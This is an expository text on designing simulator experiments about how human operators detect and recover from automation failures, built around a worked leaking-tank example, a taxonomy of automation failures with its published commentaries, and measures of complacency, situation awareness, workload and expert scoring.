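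Such tests can also reveal differences between groups that should be alike. Fourteen of the 73 touchscreen students failed the communication test at the first attempt, compared with four of the 83 desktop students, even though that phase came before either group used the simulator. The researchers had tested the desktop group first and then rebuilt the room for the touchscreens. The groups matched in age, sex and field of study, but something else may have changed in between that could explain part of the difference that seems to come from the screens.

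A pass mark is useful in a failure study only if the test covers taking over from the automation. For the tank, participants might have to hold the level by hand within 10 centimetres of its target for five minutes, three times in a row. If they failed later, the experimenter could then rule out a lack of basic skill. Practice should use a disturbance that won't appear in the experiment, such as a pump that slows down, so that nobody learns the answer in advance. Training to a criterion gives slow learners more practice than fast ones, so the experimenter should record training time. Experimenters also have to decide whether trainees should see the automation fail, a choice the AutoCAMS experiments tested.

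### What participants hear about the automation's reliability

What participants are told about the automation helps to define how much checking they should do, and so what counts as complacency. Someone who stops checking leak-detecting software is only following instructions if the experimenter said it was never wrong, but looks careless if the experimenter said it was right nine times in ten.

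What participants are told about the software's reliability also has to match what they see. Software that is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row. A participant who was told 90% and has just seen 20 correct answers therefore has good reason to think the software is better than stated. The experimenter should give every group the same statement, make sure it is accurate for the whole session, and report its wording.

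Participants also differ in how much they trust automation before a study begins. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which the automation either waited for the operator's consent or went ahead unless the operator objected. Automation that went ahead sped up responses in some tasks, but in some scenarios it raised workload and time pressure, particularly in the simpler tasks. Participants' trust ratings did not differ overall between the two versions, but their trust in automation before the session predicted how they used and judged it. Researchers can measure that trust with a questionnaire beforehand and spread trusting and sceptical people evenly across the groups.

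### Matching participants to the question

| Research question | Participants | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which display or routine task is more demanding? | Students | A pass mark, and a few operators to check that the ranking holds |
| Does a type of automation make takeovers worse? | Students, on a small-scale simulation they can master | A group with the same training who work by hand throughout |
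| Can people diagnose a fault that requires knowledge of a real plant? | Former or licensed operators | Time to learn unfamiliar panels, and a group without the automation |
| Do crew members catch each other's misses? | Licensed crews | Enough crews to treat each one as a single result |
| How long would operators at a particular plant take to respond? | Licensed crews from that plant | A simulator of their own plant, and plant records for comparison |

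## Defining and staging an automation failure

The experimenter has to decide what will go wrong, because "automation failure" covers several different events. The automation may stop, give a wrong diagnosis or stay silent when it should raise an alert. It may act on a bad sensor reading, or do exactly what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee. It may also work well while part of the plant breaks. Experimenters who choose different events test different abilities, even if they all report on "responses to automation failure".

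### One leak staged in six ways

The same tank has its level at the 2-metre target, its alarm at 1.7 metres and its heating coil at 1.1 metres. This time the pump draws 5 litres per second through each of two pipes, A and B, and the controller lets in 10 litres per second to match. Meters at both ends of each pipe show the flow. When the inflow exceeds 13 litres per second, software compares the meter readings and identifies the leaking pipe.

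Pipe B then cracks and loses an extra 4 litres per second. If all the automation works, the level settles at 1.9 metres, where the controller lets in 14 litres per second. The software identifies the leak in pipe B after just over a minute, and the operator closes that pipe and sends the whole flow through pipe A. The experimenter can keep this leak the same and add any of six faults.

| What goes wrong | What the operator sees | What it tests |
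|---|---|---|
| The automation stops, because the computer running the controller and the software loses power | A message that the automation is off; the level falls and the alarm sounds after 2.5 minutes | Taking over by hand after an obvious failure |
| The software gives a wrong diagnosis | A report of a leak in pipe A; the level holds at 1.9 metres, but the two meters on pipe B disagree | Checking advice before acting on it |
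| The software stays silent | No report; the level holds at 1.9 metres and the inlet valve is wider open than usual | Finding a problem without an alert |
| The level sensor sticks at 2 metres | No report and no alarm, because the controller, the software and the alarm all depend on that reading; only the meters on pipe B show the leak | Doubting a reading that looks right |
| Maintenance staff have throttled the supply, so even a fully open inlet valve passes only 12 litres per second | The controller is on and its valve fully open, yet the level falls and the alarm sounds after nearly five minutes; the software reports nothing | Understanding the limits of automation that works as designed |
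| The automation works, but the valve on pipe B jams | A correct report of a leak in pipe B; the operator tries to close the valve and the flow does not change | Checking that an action had an effect, and finding another way to stop the leak |

The operator also has more time in some cases than in others. The liquid uncovers the coil after 7.5 minutes if the power is off or the sensor is stuck, and after almost 15 minutes if the supply is throttled. In the other three cases the controller holds the level, so there is no deadline. If participants cope better with silent software than with a stuck sensor, the extra time alone may explain the difference.

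Researchers disagree about whether a fault such as a jammed valve counts as an automation failure when the automation itself is working correctly. The sharpest disagreement is over a Halden experiment in which a relief valve stuck open.

### Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only faults in the automation itself, which would exclude the stuck sensor, the throttled supply and the jammed valve. The broad definition covers any automation behaviour that the operator did not expect, even if the automation is working properly and the operator has misunderstood it.

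They based their case against the narrow definition on three aviation events. The best known is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which involved a system called MCAS. According to Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like the previous model. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it repeatedly pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time, as long as the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both accidents the sensor was wrong, and its false signal also distorted the captain's speed and altitude readings and set off a stall warning. The pilots were therefore already trying to diagnose several problems when MCAS began to act.

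On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, the automatic throttle wrongly entered the mode for the last moments before touchdown and cut the power, while the autopilot held the aircraft on its descent path until it stalled. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, electronics sent some flight data under the wrong label, and the errors were so brief that they got past the checks meant to reject them. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, a 2024 talk on the taxonomy, Skraaning said that the 737 MAX automation had worked "flawlessly" and as designed, and had failed by becoming uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

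The taxonomy groups failures by mechanism, meaning a recognizable pattern in how equipment, software and people work badly together. A mechanism is separate from the root cause and from the operators' response, so an experimenter can stage a stuck sensor without deciding whether corrosion or careless maintenance caused it.

| Category | Some of its mechanisms | The leak |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failures | The power is lost; a programming error or broken hardware produces missing or wrong output | Automation stops; software is silent; software names the wrong pipe |
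| Systemic automation failures | A faulty sensor triggers erratic behaviour; parallel systems work against each other; automation hides or overlooks a component failure; automation runs outside the conditions it was designed for | Sensor sticks; supply is throttled; valve jams |
| Human-automation interaction breakdowns | Automation gives misleading support, enters hidden modes, or blocks a critical action by the operator | Software names the wrong pipe, if the fault is in how its designers planned the advice |
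| Human and organizational slips and misconceptions | Operators set the automation up wrongly, misunderstand it after poor training, or switch it off by accident | None of the six; an operator who turned the controller off by mistake would belong here |

Skraaning and Jamieson treated the first three categories as problems that automation causes, and put slips and misconceptions in a separate group. Shayne Loft pointed out in a commentary on the paper that wrong advice can fall into two categories. Skraaning and Jamieson answered in a rejoinder that an elementary failure is a loss of function, while a breakdown is a weakness in the design of the interaction. That distinction is clear to a designer but not to a participant who reads "leak in pipe A".

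### The replies and the rejoinder

The journal published 15 commentaries alongside the paper. The most important objection for experimenters came from Mica Endsley, who said there was no evidence that people respond differently to the different categories. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this and said they were running experiments to find out. The experiments used a small satellite laboratory at Halden, where single operators face systemic failures on a simulated small modular reactor. In some scenarios the automation hides a process failure, and in others two automatic systems work against each other. IFE (2023) listed a talk on this work for a meeting in September 2023, and IFE (2024) listed one on a second experiment for May 2025.

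The leak suggests that the categories may be too coarse to predict how people respond. A power loss reported on the screen and software that misses a leak without warning are both elementary failures, but the operator easily notices the first and may never notice the second. How visible a failure is and how much time it leaves to respond may matter more than its category. Roberts, a commentator on road vehicles, did separate failures that drivers can readily see from those they cannot.

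Endsley also objected that the taxonomy did not separate causes from effects and that it blamed operators for slips. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that classifying failures does not require a causal model, and that they had traced most of the slips to problems such as poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that after an accident, the phrase "automation failure" leads investigators to examine the technology, while "human performance challenges" leads them to examine the operator. Neither phrase directs attention to the organization that skipped a test or the agency that should have noticed. Chiou proposed labels that can overlap, so that an operator's unfamiliarity with a system could count as both a training problem and a design problem, and thought that even an imperfect list could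 help people who test systems before use. In response, Skraaning and Jamieson reworded some entries but kept the categories separate.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted researchers to study how a whole team and its machines respond to a failure. Cooke's evidence included an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which three-person teams took photographs with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In some sessions part of a display failed, and team members worked around it by passing each other the missing information. In others, a person secretly played an intelligent machine teammate that misunderstood requests. The human members kept repeating their requests or gave up on the photograph, and some assumed that they were at fault. The two failures also differed in ways other than what the teams believed about their source, so the experiment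 does not show how much that belief alone mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson shared Cooke's general outlook but said that such broad principles were hard to build into a realistic scenario, even in a high-fidelity simulator.

Van Paassen and colleagues proposed four classes of automation failure based on how the automation works: basic hardware failures, failures caused by the design, failures of coordination with the operator, and systemic failures. They argued that operators regard any loss of support as an automation failure, whether or not an engineer would consider the sensor part of the automation. An experimenter who adopts this view would count the stuck sensor as an automation failure.

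Mumaw (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, arguing that human factors researchers should concentrate on what the interface shows the operator. It should show the automation's state and current targets, whether it can reach them, whether it is nearing a limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. On the tank, the message "inlet valve fully open, level still falling" would make the throttled supply much easier to spot. Skraaning and Jamieson called this focus too limiting, because researchers need to understand recurring failures before they can prevent them. Both positions are useful in an experiment, where the researcher can stage the failure and vary the interface.

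None of the commentaries defended the failures that experimenters usually stage. Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures in 93 driving studies, placing some studies under more than one heading. In 82 studies, the vehicle's automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Twenty-two had a takeover that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two had a systemic failure. With these counts, Kanaan and Donmez also corrected Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that nearly all experimenters relied on a sudden, unexplained loss of function.

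### How long, how many and with what warning

An experimenter usually lets the automation work faultlessly for a while before it fails, so that participants have a reason to trust it. How long they take to trust it depends on what they experience during that time. If the software correctly reports 20 leaks in an hour, participants have evidence that it is accurate, but an hour without leaks gives them no such evidence and may bore them and draw their attention elsewhere. The experimenter should therefore report both the length of the faultless period and the number of chances the automation had to go wrong.

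Staging several failures per person gives more data but changes what participants learn. Loft, whose own studies have this limitation, wrote that participants typically encounter "fixed quotas of randomized automation failure". They can learn only how often the automation fails, whereas operators at work can also learn when it fails, for example that the leak software misses leaks whenever the supply is throttled. Random failures suit a study of how people monitor unreliable automation, but a study of expertise should give failures a cause that participants could discover.

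Participants may receive no warning about software errors, a general warning or a specific one. With no warning, the wrong diagnosis of pipe A tests whether they check the meters unprompted. If they are told that the software can be wrong, the diagnosis tests whether they follow an instruction to be careful. If they are told that the software sometimes names the wrong pipe, they know where to look, and the diagnosis mainly tests whether they can read the meters. All three are legitimate experiments, but good performance after a specific warning is poor evidence of how operators would perform without one.

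If the leak always begins ten minutes into the session, participants can tell each other about it, but starting it at random adds noise to the comparison because one person may be idle and another busy with the pump. A reasonable compromise is to vary the clock time but start the leak during the same task for everyone, such as the third routine pump check.

### Matching faults for difficulty

When each participant faces several faults, the faults have to differ, or participants will repeat the last solution. The faults also have to be equally hard, because otherwise poor performance caused by a harder fault can be wrongly attributed to the form of automation.

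In the Halden experiment that Skraaning and Jamieson describe, crews first spent about 30 minutes testing the plant's pressure relief system, and during the test one relief valve stuck open. A disturbance then brought the relief system into use, and finally the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. Each time, the remedy was to close a second valve, called a block valve. The researchers wrote four variants of this scenario, each with a different stuck valve and a different disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, and randomly assigned them to four degrees of automation.

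Endsley objected that a stuck valve would hardly surprise crews after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the remedy was far from obvious and that crews varied widely in whether and when they found it. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but crews can find a task difficult without being surprised. The scenario was also a poor test of surprise because its opening phase was meant to let the crew see the fault.

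Endsley also suspected that the order of the conditions had affected the results. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that randomizing the order meets the assumptions of the design, but they agreed that a Latin square, in which every condition comes first, second, third and last equally often, would have been good practice. With few crews, random orders can be far from balanced. If eight crews each work through four conditions in a random order, there is about a 38% chance that at least one condition never comes first.

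Experimenters can also match faults by adjusting the physics. With the supply throttled, the operator of the leaking tank has almost 15 minutes, twice as long as after a power loss. Increasing the leak from 4 to 6 litres per second cuts that to about seven and a half minutes and brings the alarm forward to nearly the same time as in the power loss. But a bigger leak also makes the meters on pipe B disagree more, so it is easier to find. Since faults can't be equal in every respect, the experimenter should have a separate group handle each one without automation and compare how often and how quickly they solve it.

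### The first failure and its statistical price

The first-failure effect is people's tendency to respond especially poorly the first time that previously reliable automation fails. They often miss that failure and catch later ones more reliably. Someone who has watched the software identify the right pipe 20 times has little reason to look at the meters. After the software has identified the wrong pipe once, they will probably look every time.

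An average over several failures can hide a slow response to the first one. Suppose a participant takes 240 seconds to respond to the first failure and 60 seconds to each of the next three. The average is 105 seconds, a moderate delay that never occurred. For a plant whose automation fails once in several years, 240 seconds is the relevant figure, because its operators may never face a second failure.

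Each person has only one first failure, so a researcher cannot compare the same person's first failures under two kinds of automation. Each kind needs its own group. If eight crews are split evenly among four conditions, each condition gets two first failures, however many scenarios the crews complete.

Small groups also make good results look more reassuring than they are. Suppose eight crews each face a first failure and none of them burns out the coil. If the true rate at which crews fail is p, the chance that all eight succeed is (1 − p)⁸. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

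(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 31% (a one-sided 95% bound). If it were higher, eight successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Crews, none of which fails | Upper bound on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Detecting a difference between groups is also hard. If none of eight crews without automation fails and three of eight with automation do, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is 0.2 (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Five of the eight crews with automation would have to fail for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Continuous measures such as response time can reveal smaller differences, but a crew that never notices the failure has no response time.

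The same formula applies to what participants can learn about the automation. After 20 correct leak reports, a participant can rule out only error rates above 14%. An operator who has seen years of correct reports has much stronger grounds for trust. After a short faultless period, the first failure is probably less surprising than it would be in a plant, so a laboratory experiment may underestimate its effect.

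In practice, researchers should schedule everyone's first failure late, randomize people to groups before it, and analyse that failure separately. Any later failures can then show how people recover and adapt. Researchers who cannot recruit enough licensed crews for this should report the bound along with the result.

### Participants who expect trouble

Because of their training, licensed crews expect an emergency when they enter a simulator, as the crews Krois and Haas timed probably did. Students lack that training, but they know they are in an experiment and may guess that something will happen after an hour of uneventful monitoring.

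Expecting trouble helps more with some failures than with others. An alert crew will probably notice sooner that the inlet valve is wider open than usual. Alertness helps less when the level sensor has stuck, because most displays look normal and the crew has to know which meters to compare. Experiments in which crews expect a failure may therefore measure how well they diagnose it more accurately than how soon they notice it. A participant may also mistake a strange reading for a simulator fault and wait for the experimenter to fix it, which no operator would do at work.

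Experimenters can make participants less likely to expect a failure by running sessions in which nothing fails, but this takes many hours. If eight crews each work through ten two-hour sessions, and only one session in ten contains a failure, the study uses 160 hours of simulator time to produce eight first failures. A faster method is to include ordinary disturbances that the automation handles correctly, such as a pump that slows down. Participants still expect trouble, but they have less reason to expect it from the automation. Telling them that the study is about a new display may also help, provided that the experimenter explains the deception afterwards.

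None of these methods completely removes the expectation of a failure, so it is worth measuring. After the session, the experimenter can ask participants whether they expected a failure and, if so, when and what kind. If those who expected one responded much faster, the group average is a poor guide to how operators would respond on an ordinary shift.

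## Measuring operators before, during and after the failure

The computer log of one staged failure can contain hundreds of time-stamped entries. Researchers turn these into scores, add the operator's answers to questions and the judgements of expert observers, and then compare groups. Each score captures part of the response and can be misleading.

### One operator's log

In the example of the tank with two pipes, the simulation includes software that gives a wrong diagnosis. As in AutoCAMS, each meter stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and then shows its reading for ten seconds, so the log records which readings the operator looked up. The tank level should stay between 1.95 and 2.05 metres.

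The operator first controls the level by hand for a short period. For the next hour the controller and the software are on, and the software correctly identifies 20 leaks. Pipe B then cracks, but the software identifies pipe A instead. After this failure, the operator controls the level by hand again.

| Time since pipe B cracked | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0:35 | The level drops below 1.95 m | Plant model |
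| 1:09 | The software reports a leak in pipe A | Automation log |
| 1:14 | The operator opens the graph of the level | Mouse clicks |
| 1:20 | The operator opens the meter at the far end of pipe A, which reads 5 litres per second | Mouse clicks |
| 1:30 | The operator closes pipe A, which sends the whole flow through pipe B | Control log |
| 2:30 | The experimenter freezes the simulation and asks questions (the clock stops) | Questionnaire |
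| 3:30 | The operator opens the level graph and says the level should have recovered | Clicks and audio |
| 3:50 | The operator opens both meters on pipe B, which read 14 and 10 litres per second | Mouse clicks |
| 4:30 | The operator says that pipe B is leaking | Audio |
| 5:00 | The operator reopens pipe A and closes pipe B | Control log |
| 5:35 | The level is back at 1.95 m | Plant model |
| 5:45 | The operator opens the level graph | Mouse clicks |

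### Before the failure: what the operator checks

To measure complacency, researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, took theirs from a task analysis. For each fault in AutoCAMS, they worked out which readings a person must see to verify the software's diagnosis. Most faults required two to four readings, and the hardest also required the participant to intervene in the system and watch the result. They then counted what each participant opened between the alarm and the first repair order:

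share of necessary information = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings

To verify a reported leak in pipe A, the operator needs the meters at both ends of the pipe. If they agree, the pipe is sound. Suppose that, before the automation fails, the operator opens all ten necessary readings for the first five reports but only six of ten for the last five. The score, which is the percentage of necessary readings opened, falls from 100% to 60%. If the operator then opens only one of the two meters for the wrong report, the score for that report is 50%.

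Manzey and colleagues also scored a wider set of relevant readings, which are useful for a cross-check but not essential. If only this wider score falls, participants may just have become more efficient.

The measure's main weakness is that operators can open a reading without taking it in. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. It therefore helps to record the time spent on each reading as well. The standard can also be wrong. An operator who found the leak by comparing the inflow with the pump's flow would look careless if the task analysis had left out that method.

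Clicks reveal nothing about displays that are always visible, so researchers use eye tracking for these. A camera records infrared light reflected from the eye, and software estimates where the person is looking. The usual data are fixations, when the eye rests on one place, and saccades, the jumps between them. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest and can calculate, for example:

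share of viewing time = time on one area ÷ time on all areas

In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023) mention two more specialized scores from their earlier work with control room operators. One measures how much an operator uses the critical sources of information, and the other measures how proactively the operator monitors the plant.

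Total viewing time can mislead when a fault develops quickly. Two operators might each spend 12 of the last 300 seconds looking at the inlet valve's position, one in 12 short glances and the other in a single long look. Both looked at it 4% of the time, but the second could easily miss a leak that started just after the long look. The longest gap between glances would show the difference. Even a well-timed glance shows only where the operator was looking, not whether they took in the reading.

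### During the failure: times and errors

| Measure | Calculation | This operator |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | First repair action, right or wrong, minus the alert | 1:30 − 1:09 = 21 seconds |
| Detection time | First sign that the operator has noticed the failure, minus the moment it became visible | 3:30 − 1:09 = 2 min 21 s |
| Time to correct diagnosis | First correct statement of the cause, minus the same starting point | 4:30 − 1:09 = 3 min 21 s |
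| Fault identification time | First correct repair action minus the alert | 5:00 − 1:09 = 3 min 51 s |
| Time out of limits | Total time the level spends outside 1.95 to 2.05 m | 5:35 − 0:35 = 5 min |
| Commission errors | Wrong actions taken on automated advice | 1 |
| Omission errors | Problems missed because the automation did not report them | 0 |

Detection time depends on when timing starts. Here the operator had to detect the wrong report, which conflicted with the meters from the moment it appeared, at 1:09. Timing from when the pipe cracked would add 69 seconds that depend only on how quickly the software works. The end point is uncertain too, because an operator may notice something well before saying or doing anything about it.

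Manzey and colleagues used the log to measure fault identification time as the time to the first correct repair order. This avoids interpreting speech, but it includes the time spent planning and carrying out the repair, which in the example adds 30 seconds to the time to a correct diagnosis.

Time out of limits depends on the plant as well as the operator. Even an operator who closed pipe B at 1:09 would score about 55 seconds, because the level takes time to recover. The measure also gives every second out of limits the same weight, although five minutes at 1.9 metres does no harm and a few seconds below 1.1 metres destroys the coil. Experimenters can also report the lowest level reached.

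Operators who never respond complicate every measure of time. Ramos, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation*, propose an experiment on a simulated refinery boiler in which the alarm fails to sound while the level displays stay correct. They treat no action as a reaction time longer than the time available. Suppose seven operators respond in an average of 3 minutes and three do not respond within the 7.5 minutes available. Counting each of the three as 7.5 minutes raises the average from 3 minutes to 4 minutes 21 seconds. This average is still too low, so a study should also report how many operators never responded.

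Definitions of error also vary. Leitner and Miller (2022), in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*, describe tests of the control room of the Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3, with six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. Observers compared each crew's actions with a prepared path for the scenario and classed departures from it as omissions or commissions. They scored knowing departures from the operating manual under task performance instead. They also recorded whether the crew noticed and corrected each error, and rated the severity of uncorrected errors.

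If the prepared path includes opening both meters on pipe A, the operator in the example made one omission by skipping a meter. The table shows no omissions because its definition of an omission covers only problems that the automation failed to report. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of error used.

Some people would have blamed pipe A even without software to help them, so Manzey and colleagues compared the number of commission errors with the number of wrong diagnoses made by a group working by hand.

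### After the failure: return to manual control

To score return-to-manual performance, researchers compare how well people work by hand before and after a period with automation. Suppose the operator let the level stray outside its limits for 80 seconds in the first manual period and 110 seconds in the last. That is 30 seconds worse, but practice should have made the operator better. If a group who worked by hand throughout improved from 80 to 50 seconds, the estimated cost of the automation is:

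cost = (after − before with automation) − (after − before by hand)

cost = (110 − 80) − (50 − 80) = 60 seconds

Without the manual group for comparison, the loss would look half as large. An operator who improved from 80 to 70 seconds would seem to have lost nothing, although the estimated loss would be 20 seconds. One person's score can vary by this much by chance, so researchers compare group averages.

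The two periods must contain equally hard disturbances. Manzey and colleagues matched the faults in all five of their 40-minute blocks by type and complexity. Their participants worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had short breaks between blocks. Comparing those two blocks tests whether people can still do the task by hand, but not whether they can take over in the middle of a fault, which times and errors during the failure capture better.

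### What the operator knows

To measure situation awareness, researchers can ask operators factual questions and check the answers, or ask them to rate their own awareness.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions such as "What is the level in the tank?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's state or, for questions about meaning, a key supplied by experts. The freeze lets the experimenter ask about the situation before the operator knows how it ends.

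The freeze can also change what the operator does next. In the example, the experimenter asked about the meters on pipe B at 2:30, and the question may have prompted the operator to suspect that pipe a minute later. If response time is the main measure, the first freeze should come after the response, or a separate group should answer the questions.

The wording and timing of questions also matter. Leitner and Miller stopped each scenario three times and had the crew answer questions on tablet computers in another room. Situation awareness was their most troublesome measure. Crew members interpreted "next task" differently. One answered with a power increase and another with opening a particular valve, and both were correct. Stopping the scenario slightly earlier or later could also change which answers were correct.

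The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) measures situation awareness in process control. Its questions ask whether a variable has changed, for example from the recent past or from normal operation. Most variables in a plant are usually steady, so a simple percentage of correct answers can overstate the awareness of an operator who always says "no change". SACRI therefore uses signal detection theory, which accounts for both a person's sensitivity and their bias towards one answer (O'Brien and Feldman, *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*). *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2017) also applies the theory to situation awareness.

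Suppose that at 2:30 the experimenter asks the operator how ten readings compare with their values five minutes earlier. Six have changed: the level, the inlet valve's position and all four pipe meters. The pump's speed, the pump's flow, the coil's power and the supply pressure have not. The operator correctly reports five of the six changes, missing the inlet valve's, and wrongly says that the pump's flow has dropped.

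- Hit rate: H = 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83
- False-alarm rate: F = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

When H is at least as large as F, a common sensitivity score is:

A′ = 1 − ¼ × [F ÷ H + (1 − H) ÷ (1 − F)]

A′ = 1 − ¼ × [0.30 + 0.22] = 0.87

A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would produce 0.5. The operator's 0.87 is good, but at that moment the operator believed that the leak was in pipe A and that closing it had solved the problem. Noticing changes is weak evidence of understanding them. The score is also imprecise because it is based on only ten questions, and one more false alarm would lower it to 0.77.

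The Process Overview Measure, a later questionnaire for process plants, also covers how readings have changed. Its developers tested it in two full-scope simulator experiments. The questions refer to events in the scenario as well as clock times because people remember a process by what happened in it. Experts prepare the answers and choose changes to ask about that are visible on the displays, large compared with normal fluctuations and spread over about three minutes.

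Questions about the future are harder to score in any of these methods because the operator's next action may change the answer. Researchers can rerun the scenario without intervention to see what would have happened, but this works only near the end, once operators can no longer affect the readings.

In Halden's IPAQ, operators instead identify which process parameters matter in the current situation. Leitner and Miller used a similar question during their freezes, offering six parameters, three of them correct. They based the key on the separate answers of two simulator trainers and a process engineer. In the example, the three that matter at 2:30 are the two meters on pipe B and the position of the inlet valve, which is still wide open. The operator, who thinks that the leak is over, picks one meter on pipe B, the pump's speed and the coil's power. Only one is correct, while guessing would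 give 1.5 on average. Here the question reveals the misunderstanding that the SACRI-type score did not show.

An operator can know that the inlet valve matters without knowing how far it is open, so critics have questioned whether IPAQ measures situation awareness at all. Because so much depends on the exact questions, it helps when researchers publish them, as Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) did with their scales and instruments in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

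Self-ratings are easier to collect. Spielman, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload*, used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which has nine items rated from 1 to 7, including the complexity of the situation, spare mental capacity and familiarity. The usual formula groups the items into three scores:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

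Demand is how much attention the situation takes, and supply is how much the operator has to give. SART scores tend to be too high for people who do not know what they have missed. An operator who trusts a stuck level sensor sees a calm plant and plenty of time, and could rate their own awareness higher than a colleague who has found the fault and is struggling with it.

### How hard the operator has to work

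The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The original version weights the six ratings by how much each contributed to the load, but many researchers, including Manzey and colleagues, take the plain average. If an operator's ratings out of 100 are 60, 10, 50, 40, 55 and 55, the score is 270 ÷ 6 = 45. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means that the operator felt less successful, and participants who overlook this can distort the average.

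A single workload rating at the end of a session combines the calm hour before the leak with the leak itself. Leitner and Miller avoided this by asking for a rating over a loudspeaker every 20 minutes. Their crews used the Bedford scale, a single rating of spare capacity, and could answer within seconds while the simulation kept running. Halden's own five-item scale covers problems such as ambiguous displays and too little time for planning. It runs from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), so a high score means low workload, the opposite of NASA-TLX.

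A low workload rating during a failure is ambiguous. At 2:30 the operator would probably have reported very little workload, because the problem seemed to be over. Workload ratings are most informative alongside a measure of what the operator knew.

### Expert scoring and debriefing

A crew's work is too varied for a few response times to describe it. Halden's Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS) compares it with a solution that experts prepare in advance. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, used it with six licensed crews. Experts listed what good performance would involve in each scenario and gave each possible response 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. An expert in the control room awarded the points as the crew worked, and the score was the plain average of the items. For the leaking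 pipe, the items might be:

| Item | How experts award points | This operator |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the report before acting | Both meters 3, one meter 1, none 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the sound pipe open | Yes 3, no 0 | 0 |
| Identifies pipe B | Within 2 minutes 3, within 5 minutes 2, later 1, never 0 | 2 |
| Isolates pipe B | With the pump's flow uninterrupted 3, interrupted 1, never 0 | 3 |
| Confirms that the leak has stopped | Level and meters 3, one of these 2, neither 0 | 2 |

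The average is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. Another operator could get the same average by checking both meters and leaving pipe A open, but identifying pipe B late, interrupting the pump and never confirming the repair. The average does not show which mistakes each operator made, and trivial items count as much as vital ones. A crew that finds a good solution the experts did not think of may lose points.

Lau and colleagues point out that the score has no pass mark and is useful only for comparisons. Leitner and Miller set requirements beforehand to decide whether a control room is good enough, for example that the crew must not damage major equipment. Such requirements are less useful for comparing designs if every crew meets them. For instance, *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display* reports no deficient performance by professional crews with any of the eight alarm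 designs tested.

Lau and colleagues scored the periods before and after the first alarm separately, which distinguished monitoring from intervention. They also statistically removed the effect of workload from the scores to isolate problem solving. If automation helps people partly by reducing their workload, this correction removes a real benefit, so it is safer to report results both with and without the correction.

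Logs and scores rarely show why someone acted, but a video debriefing can. If asked about 1:30 during the replay, the operator in the example might say that 5 litres per second at the end of pipe A looked low because the pump draws 10. This answer would show that the operator looked at evidence but forgot that the flow was split between two pipes.

Experimenters should ask operators about their reasoning before revealing which pipe was leaking, because people tend to give a neater account of it once they know the answer. Leitner and Miller debriefed the crew after each trial, and the observers then agreed on the scores without the operators present. Leitner and Miller kept audio and video recordings mainly as a backup for the observers' written notes.

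### Why a slow operator was slow

Three more operators face the same leak in pipe B, but their software gives no warning. All three close the pipe ten minutes after it cracks, and the level is out of limits for ten minutes in each case. The other measures show that they are slow for different reasons.

| | Missed the fault | Misunderstood it | Planned poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a problem | 7:40 | 0:50 | 1:10 |
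| First opens both meters on pipe B | 8:50 | 1:30 | 1:50 |
| Identifies the leak | 9:10 | 9:20 | 2:30 |
| Closes pipe B | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| SACRI-type score at 5:00 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Parameters that matter, out of 3, at 5:00 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The operator who missed the fault did not know at five minutes that the plant had changed. Eye tracking could show whether the operator never looked at the inlet valve or looked but did not notice that it had moved. A more prominent display might help in either case, but a reminder to check more often would help only if the operator had not looked.

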